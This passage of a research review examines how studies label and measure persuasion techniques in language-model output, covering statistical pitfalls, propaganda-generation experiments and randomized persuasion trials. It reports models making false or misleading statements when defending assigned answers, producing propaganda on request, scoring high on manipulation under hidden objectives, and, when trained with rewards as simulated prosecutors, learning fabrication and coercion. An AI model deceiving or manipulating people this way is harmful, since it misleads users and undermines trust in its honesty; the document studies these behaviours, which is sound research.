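The positions have to match because a model argues differently for different positions. Jones and colleagues had chatbots discuss reasoning questions with people. The chatbots made false statements in 94 per cent of conversations when assigned a wrong answer to defend, and in 7 per cent when assigned the right one. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations, gave a model different stances on feminism. The model usually avoided engaging with users who challenged its anti-feminist position. The study also included conversations in which the model had no stance to defend, as a baseline for its ordinary habits.

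*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used GPT-5.1, which was not one of the models tested, to label appeals to logic, emotion and credibility, so that no model would label its own text.

Rates per turn make writers of longer messages appear to use techniques more often. If two writers each use social proof twice per 1,000 words on average, a 50-word comment has about a 10 per cent chance of containing it, and a 200-word reply about 33 per cent. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) compared models with Reddit users and gave less weight to labels on longer messages to allow for this. Rates per 1,000 words can mislead too, because padding a reply lowers the rate although the reader still sees every appeal. They also require a labeller that counts each instance of a technique, so researchers can't calculate them from yes-or-no labels for whole turns.

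### Uncertainty and repeated testing

Poungpeth and colleagues labelled 7,657 chatbot turns in their audit of everyday conversations, but every conversation began with one of only 40 questions. Turns about the same question tend to be alike, so they contain less information than 7,657 unrelated turns would. To estimate how many unrelated turns they are worth, statisticians divide the number of turns by

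1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of turns per question and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between questions. In the audit, m is about 191. If ρ were 0.1, the divisor would be about 20, so the 7,657 turns would be worth about 380 unrelated ones. The margin of error for a rate of 68.9 per cent would then be about 4.6 percentage points either way, instead of 1.

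Researchers can also estimate the margin of error by resampling. They draw 40 questions at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and keep all the turns from each question drawn. Then they recalculate the rate, repeat the process thousands of times and report the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results. To compare two models, they calculate the difference for each question before averaging, which removes much of the variation between questions.

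Resampling the questions is still needed even when the same questions are run several times. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) points out that repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary, while resampling shows how much the result might change with new questions of the same kind.

Another problem is that the audit had only ten questions per topic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests standard errors that account for clusters of related items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) objects that these still rely on the central limit theorem, which holds only for large samples, and advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points.

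Long catalogues also produce chance findings. Comparing five models in pairs on 40 techniques takes 400 tests, and about 20 of them would be significant at the 5 per cent level even if the models were identical. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, so a result would need a p-value below 0.000125. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/400, the second with 0.05 × 2/400, and so on. The largest p-value below its threshold counts as significant, as do all smaller ones.

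Jones and colleagues compared strategies using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests, which is less strict than Bonferroni. For example, if five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.039 and 0.2, only the first result is significant at the 0.05 level under Bonferroni, while the first four are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. Poungpeth and colleagues report differences in percentage points without tests or margins of error, so their smaller differences could be due to chance.

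### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Researchers sometimes want a single number for how far apart two profiles are. A common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of shares, P and Q, with their average, M:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m)

Here p, q and m are the shares of one technique in P, Q and M, and Σ is the sum over all techniques. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is measured in bits and ranges from 0, if the profiles are identical, to 1, if they have no techniques in common.

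Suppose one model's labels are 50% logical appeal, 30% framing and 20% encouragement, and another's are 30%, 30% and 40%. The averages are 40%, 30% and 30%.

- For the first model, the sum is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.3) = 0.161 + 0 − 0.117 = 0.044.
- For the second model, it is 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.4) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.3) = −0.125 + 0 + 0.166 = 0.042 (after rounding).
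- The divergence is half of each sum added together, or 0.043 bits.

Some software returns the square root of the divergence, known as the Jensen-Shannon distance, which here is 0.207. The function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, also returns the distance but uses natural logarithms by default, giving 0.172. A reader who doesn't know which version a paper used could mistake this small difference for one four or five times as large.

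The divergence also doesn't measure how much persuasion there is. Technique rates don't add up to 100 per cent, so researchers have to convert them into shares before calculating it. If one model used each technique in twice as many turns as another, their shares would be the same and the divergence would be zero.

### Five chatbots and Reddit commenters

Poungpeth and colleagues took the ten most upvoted suitable posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of how things work. They turned each post into a one-sentence question. One question was why so many more people now have trouble with gluten when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years. A language model then played the user in 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts, and ended the conversation once the user seemed to have an answer.

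Five models played the chatbot, each with a plain prompt and with a prompt to be persuasive. Each combination ran only once, for a total of 40 × 15 × 5 × 2 = 6,000 conversations. The 7,657 labelled turns appear to come from the 3,000 conversations with the plain prompt.

Even with the plain prompt, the models may have partly imitated a typical chatbot instead of answering as they normally would, because the prompt asked them to "generate the next response AI would make" in a transcript.

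Logical appeal (68.9 per cent of turns) and framing (34.3 per cent) were the most common techniques overall, but the models differed. The table shows the techniques that Poungpeth and colleagues single out for each model, and how many percentage points the model's rate for each technique is above or below the rate for all models. The last two columns compare each model's profile with that of Reddit commenters. Cosine similarity is another measure of how alike two profiles are, and its maximum is 1.

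| Model | Distinctive techniques | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Positive emotion appeal (+11.1), affirmation (+7.3), encouragement (+5.4) | 0.152 | 0.815 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Logical appeal (+9.2), evidence-based persuasion (+8.0) | 0.165 | 0.822 |
| GPT-5 | Framing (+8.3) | 0.191 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek V3 | None singled out | 0.192 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reciprocity (+7.5), reflective thinking (+6.9) | 0.217 | 0.770 |

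Technique use varied more by topic than by model. Encouragement appeared in 53.1 per cent of turns about mental health, compared with 19.6 per cent overall. Logical appeal appeared in 76 to 82 per cent of turns on each of the other three topics. If all four topics had the same number of turns, its rate for mental health would be about 40 per cent. Researchers who gave one model more questions about mental health than another could therefore easily mistake an effect of topic for a difference between the models.

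The simulated user's style usually mattered much less, but compliments were 16.4 points more common when users told anecdotes, and evidence-based persuasion was 11.8 points more common when they asked factual questions.

As a human baseline, Poungpeth and colleagues collected 372 top comments from under the same posts. Of these, 22.6 per cent used logical appeal and about 5 per cent used framing. Negative emotion appeal was 10.3 percentage points more common than in the chatbots' turns, and non-expert testimonial, such as a story about what worked for the writer, was 7.8 points more common. Threats appeared only in human comments.

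Which model is most like the commenters depends on the measure. Qwen3 had the lowest divergence from the human profile, but Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest cosine similarity to it. Poungpeth and colleagues do not say which logarithm they used or whether they took the square root of the divergence. The values 0.152 and 0.217 put the profiles well apart if they are plain divergences in bits, but correspond to only about 0.03 and 0.07 bits if they were calculated with SciPy's default settings.

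In the second case, the smallest divergence would be hard to distinguish from noise, because two random samples from the same writers would also differ a little. With 36 techniques in use and between about 240 and 700 labels on the human comments (the range the paper's figures allow), chance alone would produce a divergence of roughly 0.01 to 0.03 bits. A simple check would be to split the comments into two random halves and calculate the divergence between them.

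When models were prompted to persuade, logical appeal rose to 77.4 per cent of turns and framing rose by 18.4 percentage points. Reflective thinking, which includes asking users about their own reasons, fell by 17.6 points to 3.7 per cent. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that when models try to persuade, they rely even more on the techniques they already use most.

However, the persuasive prompt also told the model that it was an expert in simplifying complex information and that its goal was to convince the user its answer was correct. An expert who simplifies things will explain more, and a model that has to defend an answer has less reason to ask questions. A third prompt with the same expert role but no request to persuade would have separated these effects.

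### Does nearly every reply persuade?

The audit found at least one persuasion technique in 99.96 per cent of chatbot turns, compared with 63.4 per cent of human comments. Both percentages depend heavily on the labeller, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Poungpeth and colleagues chose the limit of three techniques per turn because, in early trials, one candidate labeller found more techniques than their experts did and Gemini found fewer. The prompt allowed Gemini to return no techniques, but none of its three worked examples showed a reply without persuasion. Two contained three techniques and the third contained one.

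Poungpeth and colleagues tested the labeller on the 53 chatbot replies from their agreement check and reported a precision@3 of 58.3 per cent. Precision@3 is normally the number of correct labels among the top three, divided by three, so this score would mean about 1.75 correct labels per reply. If the labeller always returned three labels, more than four in ten were wrong. The score understates the labeller's accuracy if it sometimes returned fewer than three, or if some replies contained only one or two techniques. For example, perfect labels for a reply with two techniques would score only 67 per cent.

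A second measure, accuracy@3, was 98.1 per cent, or 52 of the 53 replies. If the measure has its usual meaning, each of those 52 had at least one correct label, which supports the claim that nearly all the turns contain something from the catalogue. But with only 53 replies, the true share could be as low as about 90 per cent, so the test can't confirm a figure as precise as 99.96 per cent. The result for individual techniques is weaker. A turn with one right label and two wrong ones counts towards the 99.96 per cent, but the wrong labels still distort the profile.

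The labeller gave a correct label less often for human comments than for chatbot replies. Poungpeth and colleagues used the temperature that performed best on each kind of text. For chatbot turns this was 0, which makes the output as predictable as possible, and for comments it was 1, which adds randomness. Precision@3 was similar for comments, at 60.8 per cent, but accuracy@3 was only 73.3 per cent. This means the labeller gave no correct label for more than a quarter of the test comments, compared with one in 53 chatbot replies.

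Some of the gap between 63.4 and 99.96 per cent may come from this difference in accuracy. If the labeller returned nothing whenever it was wrong, and never found persuasion where there was none, the true rate for human comments would be 63.4 / 0.733, or about 86 per cent. Those assumptions are generous, because some errors were probably wrong labels rather than missing ones, so the calculation shows only that the gap could be much smaller than it looks.

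The comments and the chatbot replies also served different purposes. The chatbots answered someone who wanted information, while people who comment on a political story often joke or complain to one another. The catalogue widens this difference because an explanation of gluten intolerance can count as a logical appeal, while a joke may well receive no label. The 99.96 per cent figure therefore means that almost every chatbot reply did at least one of the 40 things on the list, such as explaining, encouraging or reframing, but it doesn't show whether the replies tried to change anyone's mind.

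### Three models write propaganda

In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) used GPT-4o mini to extract the main claim from each of 1,000 news articles, 553 of which a classifier had labelled as propaganda. One claim was that disagreements over customs arrangements made the Brexit negotiations uncertain. The researchers then prompted GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3 to reinterpret such claims from a biased and controversial stance and write news articles with "propaganda-style messaging". The articles had to take an extreme position, leave out opposing views and sound passionate and urgent. The researchers also used a second prompt to request neutral articles.

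GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the propaganda prompt, so the study has no technique profiles for them. Comparing developers by the profiles of the models that complied therefore leaves out how often each company's models refuse. Warning GPT-4o in its background instructions not to produce propaganda had almost no effect.

Jose and colleagues trained six classifiers on the 2019 news corpus by Da San Martino and colleagues. Each detects one technique in single sentences: name calling, loaded language, doubt, appeal to fear, flag waving, or exaggeration and minimisation. Their average F1 was 0.82 on human-written news. Another classifier, which labels whole articles as propaganda or not, flagged 99 per cent of the propaganda articles written by GPT-4o and Mistral and 77 per cent of those written by Llama.

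Two of the researchers and a member of their laboratory checked the detectors on generated text by labelling 200 articles by Llama, without seeing the detectors' labels. One of these three experts labelled all 200 articles, and the others labelled 100 each. The table shows the kappas for the number of times each technique appeared in an article.

| Technique | Between experts | Between detector and experts |
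|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.66 to 0.77 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.77 to 0.78 | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| Name calling | 0.62 to 0.63 | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| Flag waving | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.49 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.60 |
| Doubt | 0.30 to 0.46 | 0.03 to 0.37 |

Jose and colleagues dropped the technique "doubt" because agreement was low. The five other techniques account for 68 per cent of the labels in the 2019 corpus.

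The kappas for those five techniques don't establish that the detectors count accurately within propaganda, which the comparison between models requires. The 200 articles included both propaganda and neutral articles, so a detector could agree with the experts fairly well just by finding many techniques in the propaganda and few in the neutral articles. The kappas also treat every count of four or more as the same. Llama's propaganda articles later averaged 24.1 techniques, or nearly five of each type, so the kappas can't show whether the detectors count accurately at the levels that matter most.

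The experts also checked only Llama's articles, but the largest differences involve GPT-4o. Modzelewski and colleagues found that persuasive texts written by language models have a more varied vocabulary and fewer function words (such as "the" and "of") than those written by people, so detectors trained on human news may make different mistakes on model-written texts.

For their propaganda results, Jose and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction. Their test statistics suggest that each group contained roughly 100 articles.

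| Technique | Compared with human propaganda |
|---|---|
| Loaded language | More common in all three models |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | More common in all three models |
| Flag waving | More common in all three models, and three times as common in GPT-4o |
| Appeal to fear | Four times as common in GPT-4o and twice as common in Mistral, with no clear difference for Llama |
| Name calling | About a third as common in Llama and half as common in Mistral, with no clear difference for GPT-4o |

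The flag-waving result may partly come from the detector. Jose and colleagues found that it reacts to phrases such as "our state" regardless of context, and that it flagged a sentence asking for prayers after an earthquake. If GPT-4o writes "our democracy" and "our nation" more often than human propagandists do, its flag-waving count will be too high.

The counts are also per article, with no correction for length. If GPT-4o's articles were twice as long as the human ones, they would contain twice as many techniques at the same density. But length can't explain every result, because it would raise or lower all the counts together, and Llama used more loaded language than people but less name calling.

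Jose and colleagues then compared three methods of training Llama to stop writing propaganda. The training data were pairs of articles on the same claim, one neutral and one propagandistic. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the neutral articles, as examples to imitate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the neutral article in each pair. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines imitation and preference in a single step. They gave each trained version the original propaganda prompt with 250 new claims.

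| Version of Llama 3.1 | Techniques per article | Articles classified as propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.1 | 77% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.7 | 14% |
| DPO | 5.3 | 28% |
| ORPO | 1.8 | 10% |

The detectors' errors cannot account for a fall this large. Two of the experts read 50 ORPO articles without knowing the classifier's results, and one judged 49 to be free of propaganda while the other judged all 50 to be. When asked for propaganda, the ORPO version averaged fewer techniques per article than the original Llama did when asked for neutral news (2.6).

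Using fewer techniques didn't always mean producing less propaganda. The model trained with DPO used slightly fewer techniques per article than the one trained with supervised fine-tuning, but the classifier labelled twice as many of its articles as propaganda. An article can be one-sided without using any of the five techniques, for example by leaving out every fact that favours the other side.

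### More logical or more emotive than people?

Poungpeth and colleagues found that chatbots appeal to logic about three times as often as people do, and to negative emotions less often. Jose and colleagues found that models use more loaded language and exaggeration than people do. The studies differ in almost every respect, which may explain why their results seem to conflict.

| | Poungpeth and colleagues | Jose and colleagues |
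|---|---|---|
| Request | Answer a question | Write a biased, urgent article in the style of propaganda |
| Catalogue | 40 techniques, including logic and evidence | Five propaganda techniques, none of them for reasoning |
| Human texts | Popular Reddit comments | Propaganda articles |
| Unit | One turn, with at most three labels | A whole article, with no limit |

Differences in the prompts probably explain most of the conflict. Jose and colleagues also had the models write neutral articles and applied the same detectors. In those articles, all three models used less loaded language, name calling and exaggeration than human writers of ordinary news. They were more emotive than people only in the other task, where the prompt demanded passion, urgency and an extreme position. A request to persuade isn't enough to cause this change, since it made the chatbots in the audit appeal to logic even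 more.

The catalogues also limit what each study can find. The five detectors can't record reasoning, and the 40-technique list has no category for loaded language. The audit recorded three techniques per turn, so it would probably miss a few emotive words in a long explanation.

"More logical" also has a narrow meaning here, because a label of logical appeal shows only that a text offers reasoning, which may be poor. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) had 13 people and nine versions of language models debate British politics. The models took the top nine places when readers judged which side was more persuasive, but dropped substantially when the debates were scored by formal rules for whose arguments held up.

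The choice of human baseline affects the comparison as much as the choice of model. Dönmez and Falenska compared three older models with ChangeMyView comments that had changed the original poster's mind. Nearly every model message expressed trust, often by opening with "I understand your perspective". Trust was among the rarest features of the successful human comments. Knowledge and similarity were more common in those comments than in other human comments, so a study that used ordinary comments as its baseline would have reported a different gap between models and people.

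The effects of a prompt can be mistaken for a trait of AI writing, as in one real propaganda campaign. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,646 French articles from 84 websites linked to a pro-Russian influence operation with 2,385 articles by journalists at a mainstream French press group. The propaganda was vaguer, more subjective and more negative. About 11 per cent of its sentences contained quotations, compared with 32 per cent in the mainstream press. Topic doesn't explain the difference in tone, because the propaganda scored lower for objectivity on 19 of 20 topics.

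One of the websites had accidentally published the model's report on how it had followed its ten instructions, which included not mentioning other media, condemning the French and Ukrainian presidents, and speaking positively about Putin. The ban on mentioning other media could account for much of the shortage of quotations. Without the leak, a researcher might have concluded that language models tend not to cite sources. Icard and colleagues found the full list of instructions in only one article, but instructions or similar traces had leaked on 50 of the 84 websites.

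The best way to settle the apparent conflict would be to apply both catalogues to both sets of texts, with human writers given the same requests as the models. If people asked to write urgent propaganda used as much loaded language as GPT-4o, the difference would come from the request.

### Later models

The two studies profiled models such as GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 at a particular time. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the profiles are a poor guide to current systems. Later comparisons show how quickly such profiles can change.

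*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same 1,000 scenarios. GPT-4o played the user for four turns and scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, for a maximum total of 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged above 30, and their totals differed significantly from those of the other nine models. These four were also among the five most capable models on a general leaderboard. The fifth, GPT-5.4, was not in the group, which suggests that capable models need not score highly for manipulation.

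Every scenario gave the model a hidden objective and required it to write out its private thoughts before each reply, so these scores don't measure its default behavior. GPT-4o scored the thoughts as well as the replies, which meant a model could receive points for deception in text that the user never saw. Models that describe their plans more openly might therefore look more manipulative.

Yue and colleagues also tested how instructions change a model's profile. When they told DeepSeek V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for encouraging dependency fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail fell by 1.03. When they told it to pursue goals such as steering the user towards an option or prolonging the conversation, these scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36 respectively. GPT-5.4's scores for the most overt strategies did not change under either set of instructions.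 Models can therefore differ in how easily an operator can alter their behaviour, which a comparison under a single prompt would not show.

Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with people in a closely matched task. Both played the adviser and defended randomly assigned answers, and the researchers did not tell their partners whether the adviser was human. GPT-5 used mathematics in 59 per cent of its conversations and people in 13 per cent. When defending correct answers, human advisers made false statements, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with 4.8 per cent for GPT-5.

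GPT-5's messages, however, were about four times as long as people's, and the labels covered whole conversations. If people had written four times as much and used mathematics at the same rate per word, it would have appeared in about 41 per cent of their conversations, so length could explain more than half of the gap. GPT-5 flattered its partner in 8 per cent of conversations and people did so in 3.4 per cent, but at four times the length the human rate would be about 13 per cent, so GPT-5 may have flattered less per word. This calculation assumes that each extra stretch of text is equally likely to contain flattery, which is only roughly true because people tend to give compliments at particular moments.

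The labels are also less certain for this comparison because Jones and colleagues built and checked their catalogue on conversations with an earlier model, GPT-4.5. They did not check the labeller on human advisers or GPT-5, and the catalogue may lack strategies that only people use.

They also compared GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 on the same questions. Flattery fell from 40 per cent of conversations with GPT-4.5 to 8 per cent with GPT-5. When the models had to defend a wrong answer, false statements barely changed, from 97 to 96 per cent, but misleading statements rose from 66 to 84 per cent. The participants also changed, from students in the first experiment to paid online workers in the last, though that seems unlikely to explain a fivefold drop in flattery. The rise in misleading statements is less certain because agreement between the two human raters was low for that category, with a kappa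 of 0.36.

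## What technique labels reveal about persuasive effect and harm

A technique profile describes a model's writing and contains no information about its readers. To study how techniques affect readers, some researchers label conversations and check which techniques accompany larger changes of opinion. Others randomly assign the strategy a model uses and compare the results. The two methods can suggest opposite effects for the same technique, and random assignment provides much better evidence about causes.

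### Calls to action and the receptive listener

Chen and colleagues drew their ten strategies from political conversations in the second of two experiments, which together had 19,145 participants. Some participants talked with a chatbot, while a placebo group saw no political message. In part of the first experiment, another group watched a short video of a human advocate. The video raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved support for a policy by 18.7 percentage points in the direction it argued for, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8.

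To look for the reasons, the researchers used ratings of 4,790 conversations, scored from 1 to 5 on each of the ten strategies. They calculated how far opinions shifted, on a five-point scale, for each extra rating point. The shift was 0.379 for calls to action, such as urging the participant to phone a state representative. It was 0.007 for named sources and numbers, indistinguishable from zero, −0.117 for hedging, and −0.334 for argumentative framing, in which the chatbot challenges or rebuts the participant.

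These figures are too large to be plausible as effects. If they were effects, a conversation rated 5 for calls to action would shift opinion by about 1.5 points more than one rated 1, on a scale that spans only four points. More likely, the chatbot suggests phoning a representative once the participant has been persuaded, and keeps rebutting a participant who keeps objecting. Chen and colleagues warn that strategies may change in response to a participant's receptiveness, and treat the figures as associations.

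An invented example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose 40 of 100 participants are open to persuasion and move by one point whatever the chatbot does, while the other 60 don't move at all. The chatbot adds a call to action in 30 conversations with open participants and in 6 with the others. The average shift is then 0.83 points in conversations with a call to action and 0.16 in the rest, even though the calls to action had no effect.

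Chen and colleagues got nearly the same figures when they compared only conversations with the same model and the same prompt. This rules out the explanation that persuasive models such as GPT-5 merely happen to use more calls to action. It doesn't rule out receptiveness as an explanation, because participants who talk with the same model still differ in how receptive they are.

### Guilt in charity appeals

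The same problem affects research on the charity conversations that Wang and colleagues collected in 2019, where the outcome was a donation. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* reports labels for all 10,600 persuader turns in the 1,017 dialogues. When the persuader tried to induce guilt, 32.7 per cent of partners donated, compared with 56.0 per cent in the other dialogues. The gap was 23 or 24 percentage points with each of three labelling models, although one model found attempts to induce guilt in 104 dialogues and the others in 35 and 36, with only 16 in common.

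Guilt may put people off, but persuaders may also resort to it when a partner is already refusing. The timing points towards the second explanation:

| First attempt to induce guilt | Dialogues | Partners who donated |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 37 | 45.9% |
| Middle | 35 | 34.3% |
| Late | 32 | 15.6% |
| None | 913 | 56.0% |

Only late guilt differed reliably from no guilt. With 37 dialogues, the rate for early guilt has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so early guilt could be harmless or considerably damaging. The association remained after a statistical adjustment for the partner's sentiment and interest. But the labelling model rated sentiment and interest over the whole conversation, including the replies to the guilt, so the adjustment can't separate causes from reactions to the guilt.

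Reciprocity, by contrast, was associated with more donations. People donated in 72.2 per cent of the dialogues that contained it and 52.2 per cent of those that did not. The paper's example begins, "That's great! Every bit helps", and then offers to match the donation, which sounds like a reply to someone who has just agreed to give. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem in their original analysis. The only strategy significantly linked to donations was explaining how to donate, and they noted that people who already intended to give may have been more likely to ask how.

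Overall, the labels predicted donations poorly. Given one dialogue that ended in a donation and one that did not, a statistical model using only the strategy categories would rank the donation dialogue higher 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A model using guilt, reciprocity and the partner's sentiment and interest reached 67 per cent. The categories predicted poorly partly because most dialogues contained four or five strategies and 72 per cent included an appeal to norms, morality or values, so the presence of such an appeal hardly distinguishes one dialogue from another. Labelling errors also weaken any real association, and the three labelling models assigned the same strategy in only 34 per cent of turns.

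### Picking the winning argument

Written arguments are a slightly easier test, because researchers can compare two replies to the same post. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) used pairs of replies from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. In each pair, only one reply had changed the original poster's mind. Five language models scored each reply from 1 to 10 on each of the propaganda catalogue's six families, such as distraction and manipulative wording. A small classifier then used the scores to predict which reply had succeeded.

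Predictions based on scores for the six technique families were right for 61 to 65 per cent of 807 test pairs, depending on which model supplied the scores. When the same models read the original post and gave each reply a single persuasiveness score, they were right 59 to 62 per cent of the time. The six families therefore added at most a little information.

Even that gain is hard to attribute to the techniques. The prompts asked how persuasive the reply was with respect to each family, so a score combines the presence of a technique with the model's rating of the whole reply. Scores for all six families tended to fall between 6 and 8 for both winning and losing replies, which would be strange if the distraction score, for example, measured how much distraction a reply contained. Agreement between the models' scores was also poor, with kappas from 0.10 to 0.55.

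Combinations of techniques show larger differences. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, replies that appealed to logic, emotion and credibility persuaded people 57 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for credibility alone. But longer replies have more room for all three appeals, and may persuade for other reasons, such as answering more of the reader's objections.

### Assigning strategies at random

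When researchers randomly assign a persuasion strategy before a conversation starts, the listener's receptiveness can't affect which strategy the model uses. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom and 707 political issues. They prompted each chatbot to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and presenting facts and evidence. For comparison, a basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could.

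The information prompt worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Moral reframing did significantly worse than the basic prompt, and so did deep canvassing, a technique that human campaigners use in long, sympathetic conversations.

The researchers also counted checkable claims. Strategies that produced more of them persuaded more, by about 0.3 points of opinion per additional claim. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims. The prompts may also have changed the tone or organisation of the replies, and a model can follow a prompt badly, so the effect of assigning a strategy is not quite the effect of the technique an annotator would label.

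*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the quantity of information more directly. Chatbots given the information prompt competed against people, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues and could win cash bonuses. The chatbots beat the debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. Their replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

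The researchers then limited a chatbot to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its 4.1-point advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The limit also left less room for sympathy, stories and everything else, so the experiment shows that the chatbot's output per minute matters but doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. Participants' ratings suggest that the limit reduced information most, since their scores for how much they had learnt and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points each, compared with 7 for feeling understood.

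Most labelling schemes would not record this difference. An annotator who marks whether a conversation contains evidence-based persuasion would give the same label to a conversation with 12 claims and one with 37. Two chatbots could therefore have identical technique profiles but differ by four points in their effect on opinion.

### Why the findings on information differ

Chen and colleagues' result for sources and numbers could be another product of receptive and resistant listeners. A chatbot may cite more studies to a participant who keeps asking for proof, and that would hide a real benefit. But they also assigned prompts at random, using the information prompt from the 2025 experiments, and found no overall advantage over a plain request to persuade. The effects in their second experiment, in percentage points, varied by model:

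| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The loss for GPT-5 is the most convincing of these differences, because GPT-4.1 also fell in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7. The gains for Claude and Grok are less certain, because Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 each gained less than a point in that experiment.

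One possible explanation is that newer models already supply plenty of facts when asked to persuade, so the information prompt adds little and crowds out other approaches. The ratings partly support this, since every model appealed more to morals and values under the plain prompt, and GPT-5 made the most calls to action under that prompt. It does not explain why Claude and Grok were no less persuasive with the information prompt.

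The measures differ too. Chen and colleagues' rating rises with named studies and figures, up to a maximum of 5. A chatbot could get a modest rating for 30 checkable claims with no named source, or a 5 for a handful of well-documented ones. The rating could therefore be unrelated to persuasion even if the number of claims were strongly related to it. The topics may also matter, because participants have probably already heard the main arguments about the minimum wage, so a chatbot has less new to tell them than it would on many of the 707 British issues.

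The value of information also depends on the outcome measured. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, randomly assigned eight strategies to chatbots that asked people to sign real petitions. All eight raised the share who signed, by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. Information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies got the most signatures.

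Across the eight strategies, the effect on attitudes had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (0.18). With so few strategies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The results by prior support are more informative. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already had, so a technique that wins over opponents is of little use for getting supporters to act.

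The changes in opinion also faded. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Thirty-one aligned techniques and eleven misaligned ones

A technique that changes minds may do so harmlessly. Wei and colleagues tried to build that judgement into the catalogue by sorting its 42 techniques by type. They class 31 as aligned and divide the other 11 into two groups:

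- Distortive: false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours.
- Coercive: threats, social punishment, creating dependency, discouragement, belief coercion, authority impersonation (speaking as an official who is entitled to give orders) and procedural manipulation (misstating the rules of the decision, for example by lowering the standard of proof).

When the researchers trained small models to act as prosecutors before a simulated juror, fabrication rose sharply, and the number of different misaligned techniques per game rose by more than 25 per cent. To find out what the reward favoured, they labelled the techniques in 8,800 games and calculated how strongly each was associated with the juror's final belief in guilt, controlling for case, prompt and model. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the techniques with the strongest positive associations.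 Logical appeal was also positively associated with belief in guilt, so the reward did not favour honest methods over dishonest ones.

The juror's instructions make this result hard to apply to people. The juror was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that anything the prosecutor revealed was true, so an invented surveillance video counted as fact. A human juror would know that prosecutors can be wrong and would hear from the defence.

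Wei and colleagues then used the labels to change the models' behaviour. They subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned technique that the automatic labeller found in a game. In two models this cut the number of misaligned techniques by more than half, but the models also learnt to persuade less well than without the penalty. First training the models on clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini gave the best compromise. Models taught to recognise fabricated claims became nearly perfect at spotting them but used about as many misaligned techniques as before.

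The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, possibly because it depended only on whether a technique was present. A model that had invented one fact lost nothing more by inventing five others. It would have been better to base the penalty on the number of false claims. The same labeller imposed the penalties and measured the improvement, so some of the improvement could come from wording that the labeller did not detect. People who reviewed its decisions on 30 games agreed with 95 per cent of them, but they could see each decision before giving their own.

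### The same sentence with a true and a false statistic

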